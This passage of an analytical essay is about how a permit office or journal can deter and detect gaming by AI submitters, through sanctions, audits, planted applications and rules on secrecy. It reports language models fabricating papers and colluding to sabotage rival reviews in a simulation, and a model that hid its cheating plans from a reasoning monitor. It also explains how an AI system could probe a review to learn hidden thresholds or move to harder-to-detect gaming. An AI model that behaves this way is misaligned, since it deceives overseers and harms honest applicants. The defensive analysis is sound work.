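Detectors and auditors make mistakes, so the office should require stronger proof for heavier sanctions:

| Sanction | When to use it | Proof needed | Appeal |
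|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | An important statement is false or unsupported | A person has checked the statement | The applicant can correct it or ask for a new reviewer |
| Loss of fast review | The operator cannot explain a suspicious series of filings | A person has read the series and heard the operator's explanation | Written objection, with an answer within two weeks |
| Compulsory audits | The office has confirmed one gamed application | Two auditors agree | Objection to the finding while the audits continue |
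| Suspension | The office confirms a second case within a year | Two auditors agree on each case | Hearing before the suspension starts, unless lives are at risk |
| Reopening of past approvals | The same method could have worked before | One confirmed case and evidence that links it to earlier ones | Separate hearing for each building |
| Exclusion | The operator games the review again after a suspension | Evidence that it knew or ignored warnings | Hearing outside the office, and a right to reapply after a fixed period |
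| Legal liability | Deliberate deception or serious damage | The court's own standard | Higher courts |

Requiring two confirmed cases before a suspension protects honest operators that file often. At a 20% audit rate, the developer is audited about 96 times a year. Suppose the first auditor wrongly finds gaming in 2% of honest applications, and a second auditor overturns nine in ten of those findings. An honest developer then has about a 17% chance of at least one confirmed finding in a year, but only a 1.6% chance of two or more. If a developer games all 40 of its monthly applications and 45% of its audits produce a confirmed finding, it has an 89% chance of at least two in the first month.

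The office can add a fine once it has confirmed a case. Becker argues that a fine does little net harm to society because somebody else receives the money, whereas most other punishments also hurt bystanders. Suspending the developer for a month could deprive the city of 40 buildings, so the office should try fines first.

### The FDA's integrity policy

The FDA has penalized unreliable applications for decades. Investigations that began in 1988 found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal gratuities from generic drug companies and that eleven such companies had submitted false data. The agency responded with a policy set out in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991).

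If a company's misconduct raises serious doubts about its data, the FDA stops the scientific review of every affected application until it has checked whether the data are reliable. The company usually must replace a fraudulent application with a new one rather than correct it, and its chief executive or another top official must certify that the new application's contents are true. The FDA also expects the company to remove the people involved from positions of authority, hire outside consultants to look for further misconduct, and carry out a written plan of correction. FDA inspectors then check the results.

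The FDA's staff instructions, *Application Integrity Policy*, generally require a pattern or practice of misconduct before the agency stops reviewing an applicant's submissions. A pattern means more than one instance, and repeated errors due to negligence or incompetence count as well as deliberate ones. The FDA can make exceptions, such as for a drug with only one supplier. A permit office could likewise keep reviewing applications for urgent repairs from an operator it had suspended.

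The FDA's experience supports reopening past approvals. According to its *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), when the agency found fraud or discrepancies in one of a company's applications and investigated further, it usually found problems in others.

Several companies and trade groups asked the FDA to hold a hearing before stopping a review. The agency refused, saying that a pause is not a sanction and does not rule out approval. But a pause can last years. The revision history of the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* gives entry and exit dates for four companies, which spent between 18 months and ten years on the list. Of the 11 companies still on it, five have gone out of business, though the list doesn't give the reason. A permit office that copied the policy should offer a hearing within weeks, because a builder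 might go out of business during an 18-month pause.

### Bans at arXiv and AI conferences

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Examples quoted by 404 Media include references to nonexistent papers and a note from the model telling the authors to fill in a table with real numbers. After the ban, authors would have to get each paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. But arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv imposes this condition only in some cases and typically lifts it after three papers.

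Analytics Insight reports that before arXiv bans an author, a moderator must flag the evidence and a section chair must confirm it, and that authors can appeal. This process protects honest authors well but mostly catches careless ones. An AI system that removes its stray comments and checks its references could still invent results and escape a ban. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

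ICLR (2026) used software to look for invented references in submitted papers. The software compared each reference with bibliographic databases and a web search, but it made many mistakes, such as flagging real papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated, so at least three people looked at every paper with flagged references. ICLR rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references without further review, but let authors appeal. It also ran detectors for AI-written text but promised to act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence of a violation. For the 2027 conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* makes authors responsible for any substantial falsehood that a language model produces.

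NeurIPS (2026) relied much more on a detector in its position paper track, where authors could use AI only for copyediting and similar small changes. The organizers rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, and normally allowed no appeal. Another 123 papers faced rejection unless their authors could use earlier drafts to show that people had written the substance.

The organizers required less evidence from the detector when they had other grounds for suspicion. A score of 0.9 out of 1 was enough by itself. The threshold fell to 0.8 for authors with another rejected paper or several solo papers, and to 0.5 for those who had denied using AI or left out the declaration. The permit office could copy this last rule for operators that give false answers about their AI systems on the application form, though only when deciding whom to audit.

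A permitting agency should not copy the organizers' rejections that were based on a detector score alone. The organizers cite audits that put the detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%, but their own tests of permitted and forbidden uses covered only ten text samples. The detector also flags AI writing whether or not its claims are true, and an AI-written permit application may be entirely accurate.

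### Fines in court and rewards for bug reports

Courts have punished lawyers for invented citations with anything from a small fine to the loss of the case. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware fined two lawyers $3,000, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a $5,000 sanction in another case.

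In February 2026, a federal judge in New York went much further and entered judgment against a lawyer's client. The lawyer had submitted three filings with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations despite warnings from the court, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026). In the first filing, 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. Before ending a case this way, courts there consider whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, how much harm the misconduct did, whether he repeated it, whether he corrected it, and whether he is likely to do it again. The permit office could consider the same five points before excluding an operator.

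Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge, apparently the same one, also ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. A permit office with the necessary powers could similarly charge an operator for the cost of investigating it.

Open-source projects cannot fine submitters, but they can remove the reward for submitting. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, used to pay people who reported security flaws. He estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. Axios reports that he closed the scheme, then reopened it a month later without payments. Other projects ban contributors who send bad AI-written reports, and matplotlib rejected an AI agent's code because the project required a human contributor.

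In Becker's terms, Stenberg reduced the gain instead of raising the punishment. This works even against people who keep changing their names, but it also ends payment for people who find real flaws. The permit office can't make a permit worthless, so it has to rely more on penalties.

### Two models facing the same ban

The office might hope that telling an AI system about the penalty would be enough to deter gaming. Li and colleagues ran a version of their simulated conference in which language models made the decisions. Fifty agents each played ten rounds. For each research idea, an author could write an honest paper, fabricate a result or skip the idea. Fabricated papers looked stronger, but each reviewer had some chance of detecting them, and a detected author could not submit for two rounds. The instructions for authors stated both the detection probability and the ban.

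DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fabricated between 0.2% and 0.7% of its papers, depending on the version of the game. Qwen3.7-Flash fabricated between 51.3% and 56.1%.

In the main simulation, agents that calculated what would benefit them most fabricated only 3.3% of their papers, and reviewers caught three-quarters of those. The ban was therefore probably severe enough to deter an agent that calculated the odds, yet Qwen fabricated more than half of its papers. Qwen may have partly misunderstood the rules, since it tried to exceed its budget or submission limit in 50–55% of its decisions. With more room to think, it still did so in over 40%.

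DeepSeek's agents behaved much worse as reviewers. When Li and colleagues put them in colluding groups that could also sabotage rivals, group members gave an outsider's paper a falsely low score 75–80% of the time they had the chance, versus 30–32% for Qwen. The instructions mentioned a 1% audit risk and a two-round suspension for this too. Li and colleagues never varied the penalties, so we can't tell whether the threat of a ban deterred DeepSeek's agents from fabricating or they would have avoided it anyway.

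A gatekeeper therefore can't assume that an AI system will obey a rule just because it has read about the penalty. But the operator can test different systems and choose one that files honestly. Suppose the gatekeeper catches 10% of gamed applications, revokes those approvals and fines the operator $190,000 for each. An operator whose system games half of its 40 monthly applications loses an average of $200,000 a month compared with honest filing. With a system that games 1%, the operator loses $4,000. The operator has good reason to switch to the second system, even if the fine doesn't affect how either system behaves.

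### Penalties that teach concealment

The main objection to penalties is that they fall only on gaming the office detects, so they can teach a system to hide its gaming rather than stop.

Suppose an AI system can game a drainage report in two ways, and an audit detects the first 50% of the time and the second 5% of the time. If the office audits 20% of applications, it catches 10% of those that use the first method and 1% of those that use the second. With a $190,000 fine, the first method loses an average of $10,000 per application, while the second still earns $8,000. If the system switched all 40 monthly applications to the second method, confirmed cases would fall from about four a month to one every two or three months. The office might mistake this for a 90% drop in gaming, although all 40 applications would still be gamed.

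In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks, using a monitor to read its written reasoning and penalizing the model when that reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) warns in its title against relying on a monitor that no longer finds anything.

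A permit office would teach concealment more slowly, because it might impose four penalties a month, while the OpenAI model received its penalties during intensive training. But a system with persistent memory could retain a record of every penalty, and a vendor could combine these records across customers. People adapt to detection too. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv's tools have a short useful life, partly because users react to them.

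One reply to the objection is that the office should penalize operators, who can replace a system that games the review. This is a good reply if operators expect the office to catch the gaming eventually. If they don't, they have more reason to choose the system that hides it best. In the example above, the developer would earn $320,000 a month from a system that used only the second method.

The office therefore has to get better at detecting hidden gaming as well as raise its penalties. It can measure the finished drain, which works however cleverly the system wrote the report. It can also withhold what made it suspicious, but it has to show the operator which statement was false and how it knows, or the operator can't appeal.

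The office could also waive the fine for operators that report their own system's gaming. These operators would still give up the $10,000 gain, so with a $190,000 fine, reporting would save them money only if the office had more than a 5% chance of finding the gaming anyway. Operators would therefore report the kinds of gaming that auditors often catch, but few of the well-hidden cases.

### Operators who did not know

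Some operators will not know what their system did, as the operator in the matplotlib case said of his agent's post. If ignorance were a complete defense, operators would have a reason not to check what their systems do.

The FDA treats the acts of a company's employees and agents as the company's own. Courts can also penalize a client for a lawyer's conduct, as in the New York case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client's likely remedy is to sue the lawyer for malpractice. An operator could similarly try to recover a fine from its vendor, although the vendor's contract might rule this out.

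Other institutions make some allowance for ignorance. The Delaware judge found that a third lawyer had also broken professional rules but did not fine him. He had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. According to CERN Courier, arXiv typically holds all coauthors responsible for a paper, but only if they agreed to be listed. If a member of a large collaboration posts a paper without permission, arXiv lets the collaboration impose the main penalty and doesn't suspend everyone on the list.

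The permit office should treat correcting an approval and punishing the operator as separate decisions. Suppose a homeowner's AI system invents a soil report without her knowledge. The office should still revoke her permit, because the ground may not support the house, but it should let her file again without a fine. The developer files 480 applications a year and has the resources to check a sample of them against the original records. If it never does, the office can fine it for negligence. After one confirmed case, the developer can no longer claim it had no reason to check.

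The twenty small builders may have bought their vendor's system in good faith, and they may all be unable to see how it uses the shared memory. If the office confirms that the system games applications, it should stop accepting new applications from it for all twenty builders at once. It should also give them time to refile their pending plans by other means. It should fine only the vendor, if the law allows, and any builder that knew about the gaming.

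## Weighing the costs to honest submitters

Every defense against gaming also affects honest submitters. Secrecy is especially hard to justify because it does the most harm to people who submit only once, while an AI system with persistent memory can work out the hidden rule from its past submissions.

Suppose the permit office requires a drain of at least 340 liters a second but doesn't publish the figure. A homeowner's engineer knows only that it is between 300 and 500. To be 90% sure of passing, the homeowner has to install a drain of 480. If each liter a second costs $20, the 140 she didn't need cost her $2,800. If there are eight such criteria and she is 90% sure of meeting each, she has only a 43% chance of approval. The developer's AI system needs two months to find all eight thresholds, using plans it was going to file anyway. After that, secrecy no longer hinders the developer, but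 every new homeowner still has to guess.

The office can measure a drain, so it has little reason to hide that figure. For a criterion that is easy to fake, it has to compare the damage that secrecy prevents with what secrecy costs honest applicants. Suppose the AI system would game all 40 of its monthly applications if it knew the criterion, and each gamed approval does $20,000 of damage. If the system takes two months to learn the criterion, secrecy prevents $1.6 million of damage. But if the office withholds the criterion for a year and 900 honest applicants file each month, each only once, secrecy affects 10,800 of them. It is then worthwhile only if it costs each of them less than about $150.

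### Who pays for a higher bar

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the "social burden" of a rule as the least that someone who deserves approval must spend to get it, averaged over all such people:

B(f) = E[min c(x, x′) | y = 1]

Here x is a person's real features, and c(x, x′) is the cost of presenting features x′ instead. The minimum is over all x′ that the rule f accepts, and y = 1 means that the person deserves approval.

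In Milli and colleagues' model, looking more deserving always takes effort, and every approval rule amounts to a minimum on how likely an applicant seems to deserve approval. An institution that ignored gaming would set this threshold at 50%. Raising it keeps out some people who would have gamed their way past the old threshold, but deserving people below it also have to do more to reach it. Milli and colleagues prove that any accuracy gained this way increases the social burden. They suggest that institutions consider thresholds between 50% and the one that maximizes accuracy.

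In the drainage example, the office raised its bar from 70 to 89 because submitters could buy points at $500 each. If deserving applications are spread evenly between 70 and 100, the social burden rises from nothing to about $3,000. For applicants whose AI system adds a point for $10, the burden rises to only about $60.

Milli and colleagues also prove that the gap in burden between two groups widens as the bar rises if raising a score costs one group a fixed multiple of what it costs the other. Under mild conditions, the gap also widens if deserving members of one group tend to have lower scores. They found this second kind of disadvantage in 301,536 US credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. When they simulated a lender raising its bar, the burden on Black borrowers grew faster. They used real scores but had to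 assume what it costs to raise one.

These results treat every change as gaming. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) lets applicants choose between gaming and improvement, and finds that a stricter bar can lead unqualified people to improve. In its model, improvement takes more effort than gaming but tends to raise a score further, so gaming may no longer be enough to reach the new bar. That is plausible if a builder can polish a report only so far, but not if polishing takes almost no effort.

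### One bar for two groups

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a gatekeeper that must apply one rule to two groups with different gaming costs. Suppose homeowners still pay $500 a point for polish, but the developer's AI system pays $400 and can profitably buy up to 24 points instead of 19. The right bar is then still 89 for homeowners but 94 for the AI system.

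With a bar of 89, the office wrongly approves AI-filed plans that deserve 65 to 69. With a bar of 94, it correctly rejects those but also wrongly rejects homeowners whose plans deserve 70 to 74. A bar of 92 leads to some errors of both types. Hu and colleagues prove that under every rule worth considering in their model, all the gatekeeper's mistakes favor the group that can game more easily and count against the other. This includes rules that combine several features, if costs are linear.

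At $10 a point, no bar stops the AI system, so every point above 89 only adds to the number of homeowners wrongly rejected.

Paying for part of homeowners' polish, perhaps through a free drafting service, could leave them worse off. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the gatekeeper pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and then raises its passing threshold from 0.398 to 0.546, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some qualified members of that group who used to pass are rejected, and those who have to polish to pass spend more than before, even with the subsidy. The other group is also worse off, and only the gatekeeper benefits. The office can avoid this by promising not to raise the threshold when it offers help.

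### Learning the rule from neighbors

People who can't see a rule often ask others who have applied. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models two groups whose members see only their own group's past applications and scores. The scores are weighted sums of features, and each group estimates the weights from its own examples, so it can't learn anything about a feature that never varies among them. If everyone a homeowner knows built on flat ground, she can't learn from their results how the office judges slopes. The model assumes that people put no effort into features they have no evidence about.

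The gatekeeper in this model chooses the rule that produces the most real improvement across both groups. One group can still end up worse than it started if the groups also face different kinds of costs, because a large gain for one group can outweigh a smaller loss for the other. If one group's costs are a multiple of the other's, neither gets worse, but they can improve by very different amounts.

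Bechavod and colleagues simulated this with real data, assuming that people learned only from their own group. In US income data, the gap in improvement between people from Western countries and everyone else was 0.66 in the model's units, and the gap between younger and older people was 0.15. They also proved that if everyone knows the rule, using the most accurate rule makes no group worse. This gives a gatekeeper that cares mainly about accuracy some reason to publish its rule.

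The developer's AI system doesn't depend on neighbors. If its record has nothing about slopes, it can vary the slope in its next few plans.

One result seems to favor partial secrecy. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, give two groups an equally noisy description of the rule and find that the gap between them is often smallest when the noise is moderate. But a small gap can mean that nobody benefits. In the simplest case, with one feature and applicants who take the description at face value, the average gain from responding is:

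(θ² − σ²) / 2a

Here θ is the feature's true weight, σ is the noise level and a is how hard it is for the applicant to change. Applicants who can change easily gain more than others when there is little noise, but they lose more when there is a lot because they put a lot of effort into the wrong changes. They do as well as applicants who find change harder only when σ = θ, and then neither group gains. Both groups do best with full information.

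In the model, both groups also face the same noise. Partial secrecy couldn't keep the noise equal for long at the permit office, because the AI system learns more about the rule from each decision.

### The case for publishing rules

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and that officials must apply them as announced. He held that a system that fails completely on any of these eight requirements is not a legal system at all, and that nobody can have a moral duty to obey a rule that officials keep secret from them.

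Fuller allowed few exceptions. One of his examples is a government that funds secret research into a new weapon. *The Many Faces of Secrecy* takes him to mean that only something like an emergency could justify even this kind of secret law, which gives citizens no rules to follow. A minimum drain size is a rule that applicants must follow, so Fuller's argument counts strongly against hiding it. It counts much less against hiding which sites the office will visit, because an applicant can comply fully without knowing.

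Fuller's last requirement also applies to the permit office. Reviewers who approve any drainage report with a signed calculation and a map aren't applying the rule in the code. The homeowner still follows that rule, but the AI system has learned to submit whatever reviewers approve. Publishing the code more widely won't fix that, so the office has to change what its reviewers do.

In *The Rule of Law and Equality*, Gowder bases the moral value of the rule of law on equality and requires that laws be available to citizens. On this view, a secret that one applicant has worked out is worse than one nobody knows, because it gives that applicant an advantage over everyone else.

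In *Secret Law*, Manes (2018) accepts that secrecy can serve a purpose, such as stopping people from getting around a rule. He writes about national security, but his five tests for a secret rule also suit a permit office. The tests measure how much the rule affects the public, how unexpected it is, how much detail the government discloses, how long the secrecy will last and how deep it goes. A hidden fire standard does badly on the first test because it can stop someone from building a home. A secret choice of ten checks does better if the office publishes all 100 requirements and draws a new set for each application.

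The argument is weaker for private institutions such as journals, because a rejected author can try another journal, whereas a homeowner must apply to the city where her land is.

### Acoustic separation

Dan-Cohen's *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) makes the best-known case that some legal rules can reach officials without reaching the public. Following Jeremy Bentham, he distinguishes conduct rules, which govern how the public behaves, from decision rules, which govern how officials judge. "Do not steal" is a conduct rule, and an instruction to judges about punishing thieves is a decision rule.

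Dan-Cohen imagines "acoustic separation", in which the public and officials sit in separate soundproof rooms and each group hears only its own rules. The public can then be given strict rules for conduct while officials judge violations more leniently. If the public learns of this leniency, the strict rules may have less effect on how people behave. Dan-Cohen argues that real criminal law often comes close to this arrangement by sending different messages to different audiences.

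Technical language can keep a message meant for lawyers separate from the one meant for the public. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) gives the example of a judge who declares that ignorance of the law is no excuse while excusing an ignorant defendant in terms that only lawyers understand. AI models have made this separation less reliable, since anyone can now ask one to explain a legal opinion in plain words.

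An AI submitter can break the separation between the published rule and the one reviewers apply without reading the reviewers' instructions. Suppose the office publishes the minimum drain capacity of 340 liters a second but tells reviewers to overlook shortfalls of up to 5%, because honest people make measuring errors. The AI system guesses that reviewers might allow up to 10%. It then needs only six verdicts, collected in less than a week, to find the real limit of 323 liters. The developer saves $340 a building, or about $163,000 a year, by building smaller drains.

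The homeowner still aims for 340, so the office now holds her to a higher standard than the developer. Ending the tolerance would remove her protection against an honest mistake. The office could instead base leniency on the applicant's record, since a submitter that falls 5% short on 40 plans in a row isn't making mistakes.

Separation can survive where each person sees few decisions. A criminal defendant, for example, doesn't come before the same judge 480 times a year, and so has little chance to learn how lenient the judge is. Separation can also survive where officials decide by lot, because past draws don't reveal the next one.

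Dan-Cohen concludes that sending different messages to different audiences is compatible with the rule of law, but he doesn't think this makes it legitimate. He also thinks it involves moral dilemmas that the law can't escape. A permit office has a further difficulty if its most frequent filer can learn the rules meant for officials and nobody else can, because the office would then lose the benefits that Dan-Cohen's argument depends on.

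### What an AI submitter is owed

The moral reasons for explaining a rejection, like the legal ones, mostly concern the people an AI system files for. An explanation lets someone contest a mistake, decide what to do next and see that officials took their case seriously. The developer needs those things, and the family waiting to move into one of its houses may need them too, but the AI system won't live in the house or lose money on it.

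People disagree about whether AI systems have interests of their own. Even if some do, it isn't clear that rejecting a building permit would harm them. The office can therefore withhold its reasons from an AI system without wronging it, as long as the people the system files for can get them. Access to those reasons matters especially for an applicant who relies on an AI system because of a disability or because she doesn't speak the city's language. Sending the reasons only to a human could leave her worse off than other applicants.

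If the office sends the same type of letter for every application, applicants still end up with unequal knowledge, because the developer can learn things from 480 letters that the homeowner can't learn from one. The office can reduce this inequality by telling the developer less, which may only delay it, or by telling the homeowner more. Once the AI system has learned a criterion, the office loses little by publishing it, and doing so removes the developer's advantage.

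### Separate rules for AI and human submitters

In the example with two groups, separate bars of 89 for homeowners and 94 for the AI system would remove all the errors. Hu and colleagues rule this out because institutions can rarely apply different rules to different social groups, especially legally protected ones. That objection doesn't obviously apply to rules that differ by who prepares the paperwork.

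Separate bars would still be unfair to honest operators. A developer whose plan deserves 90 and whose AI system has added no polish would have to add four points of polish to pass. A lower bar could also do some harm to the people it is meant to help. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that if an institution equalizes acceptance rates without anticipating gaming, disadvantaged applicants can have less reason to improve.

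The rule would be hard to enforce, too. At $400 a point, passing as human would save the developer $2,000 an application, or $80,000 a month, which is enough to pay a clerk to retype the plans. The rule would also punish anyone who honestly disclosed AI use on the application form. Many homeowners will use AI to write their own plans, so the office would have to decide how much help makes someone an AI submitter.

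The office would do better to keep one standard and ask for different evidence. It could require an independent soil report from anyone who files more than, say, ten applications a year, whether a person or an AI writes them. The office can count filings much more easily than it can tell who wrote them, although it would have to count linked companies together. An honest developer could meet this requirement without polishing the application's wording.

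### Who bears the cost of each defense

The figures below come from the permit office examples:

| Defense | First-time applicant | Honest frequent filer | AI submitter that games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdicts | Four or five attempts to fix one unnamed fault | Delays until it learns the rule | Two months of learning |
| Undisclosed criteria | Guesswork on every project | Guesswork at first | Two months of learning |
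| Randomly drawn reviewers | A verdict that depends partly on luck | Luck that mostly evens out | Less use for what it knows about individuals |
| Deep audits of 20% | A one-in-five chance of delay | About eight audits a month | An average loss, if penalties are high enough |
| Cap of two applications a month | Usually nothing | 38 of 40 projects blocked | Learning takes 20 times as long |
| $500 fee after two free applications | Usually nothing | $239,000 a year | The same fee, which gaming can repay |
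| Detection of probing | A 2% chance of a wrong flag | A 55% chance of a wrong flag each month | A risk of discovery |
| Penalties | A small risk of false accusation | A larger risk, because it has more audits | Fines and lost approvals, if caught |

Verdicts without reasons and undisclosed criteria distribute the burden worst, because the AI submitters they target can recover from them and first-time applicants can't. Caps and fees spare first-time applicants but can ruin an honest developer. Audits treat all applications alike, and the office can compensate honest applicants for most of the burden.

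### Safeguards

An office that keeps some criteria secret should let applicants appeal to someone who wasn't on the original panel. Requiring evidence of a specific mistake stops an AI system from appealing every rejection, but a homeowner can't find a mistake about a criterion she has never seen. The office could waive this requirement for each applicant's first appeal in a year. The homeowner would then get an explanation for her only application, and the waiver would cover just one of the developer's 480.

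Someone outside the office should inspect the secret criteria. The city council could appoint an inspector to read them and report publicly on whether each one still serves its purpose. Using the plans that deep audits found to meet the real standard, she could compare how often reviewers had rejected first-time applicants and frequent filers. She could also ask those applicants what they spent on passing review, which would give a rough estimate of the social burden. Manes adds that the scope of secret law should never itself be secret, so the office could publish a list of the subjects on which it has undisclosed criteria.

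Compensation for audits should depend on what the applicant loses. A flat $500 per audit would pay the developer about $48,000 a year for 96 audits, which may be more than the audits cost the developer. The same $500 might not come close to covering a homeowner's loss if a mortgage offer expires during the delay. The office could pay a small fixed sum to everyone who passes an audit and reimburse larger losses that an applicant can document.

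Secrecy should also have an expiry date. If the office published the criterion in the opening example after two months, secrecy would affect 1,800 one-time applicants instead of 10,800. Keeping the criterion secret would then be worthwhile if it cost each of them less than about $890, up from $150. The right date depends on how quickly the fastest submitter can learn. A cap on applications would slow the developer's AI system but not twenty small builders who share a memory, so the office should base the date on the largest group that might pool its results.

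## Testing whether the defenses work

Suppose the permit office picks its panels at random for a year, and the approval rate for the developer's applications rises from 70% to 90%. The AI system may have learned to game the review despite the random panels, the developer may have started designing better buildings, or the reviewers may have become more lenient. A fall would be just as hard to interpret, since it could mean less successful gaming, worse buildings or stricter reviewers.

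*AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform with AI reviewers, reports that resubmitted papers generally got higher median scores than first submissions. It presents this as a sign that authors used the feedback to improve their work. But scores would also have risen if authors had only learned what the AI reviewers score highly.

### The approval gap

The office can separate these explanations by checking what it approved. Its "approval gap" is the share of approved applications that later turn out not to meet the standard, either in a deep audit or in use, for instance because a drain floods the street. If the gap was 10% for everyone at the start of the year, the figures at the end suggest why the developer's approval rate rose:

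| Gap among the developer's approvals | Gap among everyone else's | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | The developer's plans improved |
| 30% | 10% | The AI system is gaming the review |
| 20% | 20% | Reviewers became more lenient |

A wide gap for the developer alone could also mean that reviewers had grown used to its plans and stopped reading them closely, as the code reviewers may have done with AI-written code. The permit office could check by filing its own defective plans in the developer's usual format. If reviewers miss more defects in those than in other plans, habit is part of the problem.

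The office should also track how the gap changes as a submitter files more applications. A gap that is wide from the first application may just mean the builder is careless, while one that widens with experience suggests that the builder is learning to game the review. The office should count the twenty small builders as one submitter, since they share a memory.

One submitter provides little data. At a 20% audit rate, the office audits about 77 of the developer's approved plans a year, or 38 in each half. That gives it a better than even chance of detecting a rise in the gap from 10% to 30%, but only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%. The office should also audit some rejected plans, because it could shrink the gap by rejecting almost every plan.

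User satisfaction can't replace this measure. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) models a research community in which authors choose between exploring and writing for acceptance, and reviewers choose between assessing carefully and judging by appearances. When writing for acceptance gets easier, reviewers have more to read and judge by appearances more often, which further rewards writing for acceptance. The system can keep running and satisfy the people in it while the value of what it accepts declines.

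### Planted applications

The first test measures how often reviewers catch defects that the office put there itself:

1. Take real plans that passed a deep audit, get the owners' permission to use them, and change the names and layout.
2. Put one defect into each copy, such as an undersized drain or a soil report for another plot. Make some defects obvious and others subtle, and create some by leaving information out.
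3. Have an engineer confirm that a careful reader could find each defect in the paperwork.
4. File the copies through the usual channel, mixed with some unaltered plans.
5. Record whether the panel rejected each plan and whether its reasons named the defect.
6. Cancel any approval immediately, and tell the reviewers afterward.

The unaltered plans show how often reviewers reject good work. Without them, a panel that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

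To compare two arrangements, such as panels drawn by lot and panels of whoever is free, the office needs enough planted applications in each arm. If the true catch rates are p₁ and p₂, the number per arm is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to 5% significance and 80% power, meaning the office has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of finding one that exists. For catch rates of 80% and 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 planted applications in each arm. Distinguishing 80% from 70% would take about 290 in each.

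Two arms of 80 mean 480 extra readings. Spread over six months, that adds less than 3% to the reviewers' work.

### What reviewers missed

Medical journals have run the best-known tests of this kind. In a 1998 trial, Godlee et al. added eight weaknesses to a paper already accepted by a general medical journal, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average, and according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number found.

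Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analyzed a larger trial at the BMJ, a medical journal. Its 607 reviewers received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, they found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

The trial also tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) report that trained reviewers found about three major errors on average in the second paper, while untrained reviewers found 2.13. Six months later, the difference was no longer significant.

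These figures understate how well the reviewers did as gatekeepers. The untrained group found an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors in the second paper, yet 76% of them correctly recommended rejecting it. Schroter and colleagues suggest that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. Putting only one defect in each planted plan avoids that problem.

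*BadScientist* (2025) found that AI reviewers often recommended accepting fabricated papers even after flagging concerns about their integrity. The office therefore has to record both the reviewer's verdict and the reasons for it.

Two studies from November 2026 planted errors for AI reviewers to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments.

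Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, come closer to what the permit office needs. They planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and gave 12 AI reviewers both the altered papers and clean copies. The best detection rate was 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on clean papers were clearly false.

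The share of errors caught depended heavily on the model and the prompt. With the same one-sentence prompt, three leading models caught 60.5%, 36.7% and 11.9% of the astrophysics errors, and a more detailed prompt raised the lowest figure to 37.3%. Newer models have come out since, so the rankings are probably out of date. A gatekeeper that uses an AI reviewer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

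Few studies directly compare AI reviewers with human ones. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws.

### Covert tests at airports and an insurance marketplace

Governments use undercover staff to test their security screening. In 2015, investigators posing as passengers got mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). A head of the Transportation Security Administration had earlier objected that such testers know the screening procedures better than any terrorist could. This objection is weaker at the permit office, because an AI submitter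 that remembers 480 decisions may know the procedures about as well as a tester does.

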